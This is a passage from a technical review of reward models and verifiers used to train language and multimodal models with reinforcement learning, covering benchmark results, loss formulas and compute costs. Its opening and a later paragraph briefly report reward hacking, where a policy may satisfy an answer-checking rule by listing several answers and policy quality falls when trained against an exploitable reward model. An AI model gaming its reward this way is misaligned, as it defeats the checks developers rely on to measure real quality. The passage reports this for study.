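Training longer with the rule eventually made the policy worse, possibly because a policy can satisfy such a rule by listing several answers, though the paper does not test this. The rule was also a weak baseline, since the mathematics reference answers averaged more than 30 words. The same model graded the final tests and labelled the verifier's training data, so the grades may favour the verifier. That model agreed closely with GPT-4o, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

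This verifier could accept "seventy degrees" for the triangle, but it would need a reference to judge the description of the dog, and even then it would give a lower score to a good description that mentioned different details.

### Several scores inside one model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one text-only model to output both an ordinary preference score $r$ and a rating $q_k$ for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. For a preference pair and a separately rated response $y$, the loss is

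$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big) + \sum_k \big(q_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

where $s_k$ is the rating that $y$ received for attribute $k$. The two outputs share the rest of the network, so each kind of data can improve both.

With a two-billion-parameter model and 40,000 preference pairs, the extra ratings raised the preference score's average accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0%. Accuracy improved most on safety, from 66.2% to 81.1%. On difficult chat it rose only from 37.5% to 44.1%, still worse than guessing. For a larger model, joint training raised the accuracy of the attribute ratings from 66.0% to 79.9%.

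The joint model was also harder to exploit. A policy's quality rose and then fell when it was trained against an ordinary reward model, but kept rising when it was trained against the joint model. However, a larger reward model measured that quality, and it may share some of the smaller one's mistakes. The paper also proves that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute rating, but the guarantee includes an error term that could be large enough to make it useless.

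For images, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built VL-MDR, which scores a response on 21 dimensions, such as object location, counting and geometry. It picks the three most relevant to the prompt and averages them:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{21} \alpha_k(x)\,\sigma\big(s_k(x,y)\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on dimension $k$. The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1 and are zero for the 18 other dimensions. They depend only on the prompt, so every rollout for the photograph is scored on the same criteria. VL-MDR has almost the same overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench as Skywork-VL Reward and starts from the same base model, but its accuracy varies much less across categories, at 71.3% on general questions, 75.2% on hallucination and 69.1% on reasoning. The training data also differ, so the dimensions may not fully explain the difference. The dimensions cannot make up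 for missing examples, and code accounts for only 0.1% of the labels.

### Chat prompts that improve mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption behind the results so far that a developer needs an accurate reward on mathematics to improve mathematics. They trained the text-only model Qwen3-4B-Base in runs of 5,000 prompts each, using the same training method and varying only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, open-ended chat, or half-and-half mixtures. The reward came from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a text-only reward model with eight billion parameters that scores responses without a reference answer.

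| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixture, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
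| Mixture, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

A model trained on chat with the reward model did as well on MATH500 and code as one trained on mathematics with the verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. The chat-trained model was far better at conversation but slightly worse on the hard AIME problems.

A second run of the mixture scored by the reward model differed from the first by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks, so the differences on MATH500 mean little. The chat differences are much larger. They shrank with a different AI judge, but the order stayed the same, with AlpacaEval scores of 21.9% for chat training and 8.9% for the verifier. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama-3.2-3B gained much less in mathematics from either reward, rising from 43.6% on MATH500 to about 47%.

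Training probably made the model more reliable at using abilities it already had. It reached 76.4% on MATH500 with only 1,000 chat prompts. On AIME, chat training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by half, but with 32 attempts per problem the share rose only from 33.3% to 36.7%. A short run like this does not show whether a reward model can keep improving a model's mathematics once the easy gains are gone.

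The last two rows of the table compare a single reward with a hybrid. Adding the verifier raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. But Yin and colleagues divided the chat scores by 20 in the hybrid run to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and a different divisor would have changed how much the chat prompts counted. Training with the verifier first and then on chat did better on mathematics, reaching 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, with twice as much training.

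### How far this applies to images

None of these runs included images. In Yin and colleagues' study, training with a reward model on mathematics prompts scored within a point of training with the verifier on MATH500. In the BaseReward test, training with the reward model alone scored 2.2 points lower on MathVista than training with the rule. Multimodal reward models may be worse at evaluating mathematics. Chat training might also help a model with the arithmetic in a geometry problem without helping it read the labels on the diagram.

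Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *You Only Judge Once*. They trained a multimodal policy with GRPO and a single reward model that scores all the responses to a prompt together. Open-ended answers improved substantially, while results on standard benchmarks held steady. These results support using a single reward, but they fall short of the gains in mathematics and code that Yin and colleagues found. The closest multimodal evidence for such gains is the 2.5-point rise that *SFT or RL?* reports after open-ended prompts and a learned reward were added. The missing experiment would train one multimodal model on photographs with a reward model and another on geometry with a verifier, then test both models on both tasks.

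### The cost of each approach

Building a strong reward model takes a lot of resources. BaseReward used 64 high-end Nvidia processors and its 2.8 million pairs, and DT2IT-MRM needed many calls to GPT-5.2. Less demanding methods are appearing. *MSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on text data can keep improving a multimodal reward model without more multimodal examples. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained only a few thousand parameters on top of an existing model, teaching it to score a web caption above an altered copy. This took no human preference labels and about a thousandth of the computing of ordinary fine-tuning. The largest version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench.

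Once a reward model exists, using it need not add much training time. On the same mathematics prompts, Yin and colleagues' training took 3.0 hours with the reward model and 2.6 with the verifier. Judges that compare responses in pairs require far more computation. For eight rollouts, the BaseReward team had R1-Reward make 56 comparisons, while BaseReward needed to produce only eight scores.

Rules take little compute to run, but people have to write and test them, as the GLM team did for each domain, and rules cover only some questions. Su and colleagues found that rules could check 60.3% of the mathematics answers in their exam data and 45.4% of the answers from many subjects. A model-based verifier covers more questions, but someone has to supply the reference answers.

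Researchers would still need to test a single reward model on each task separately. Li and colleagues trained two versions on different halves of the same data, and the two tied on the overall benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.
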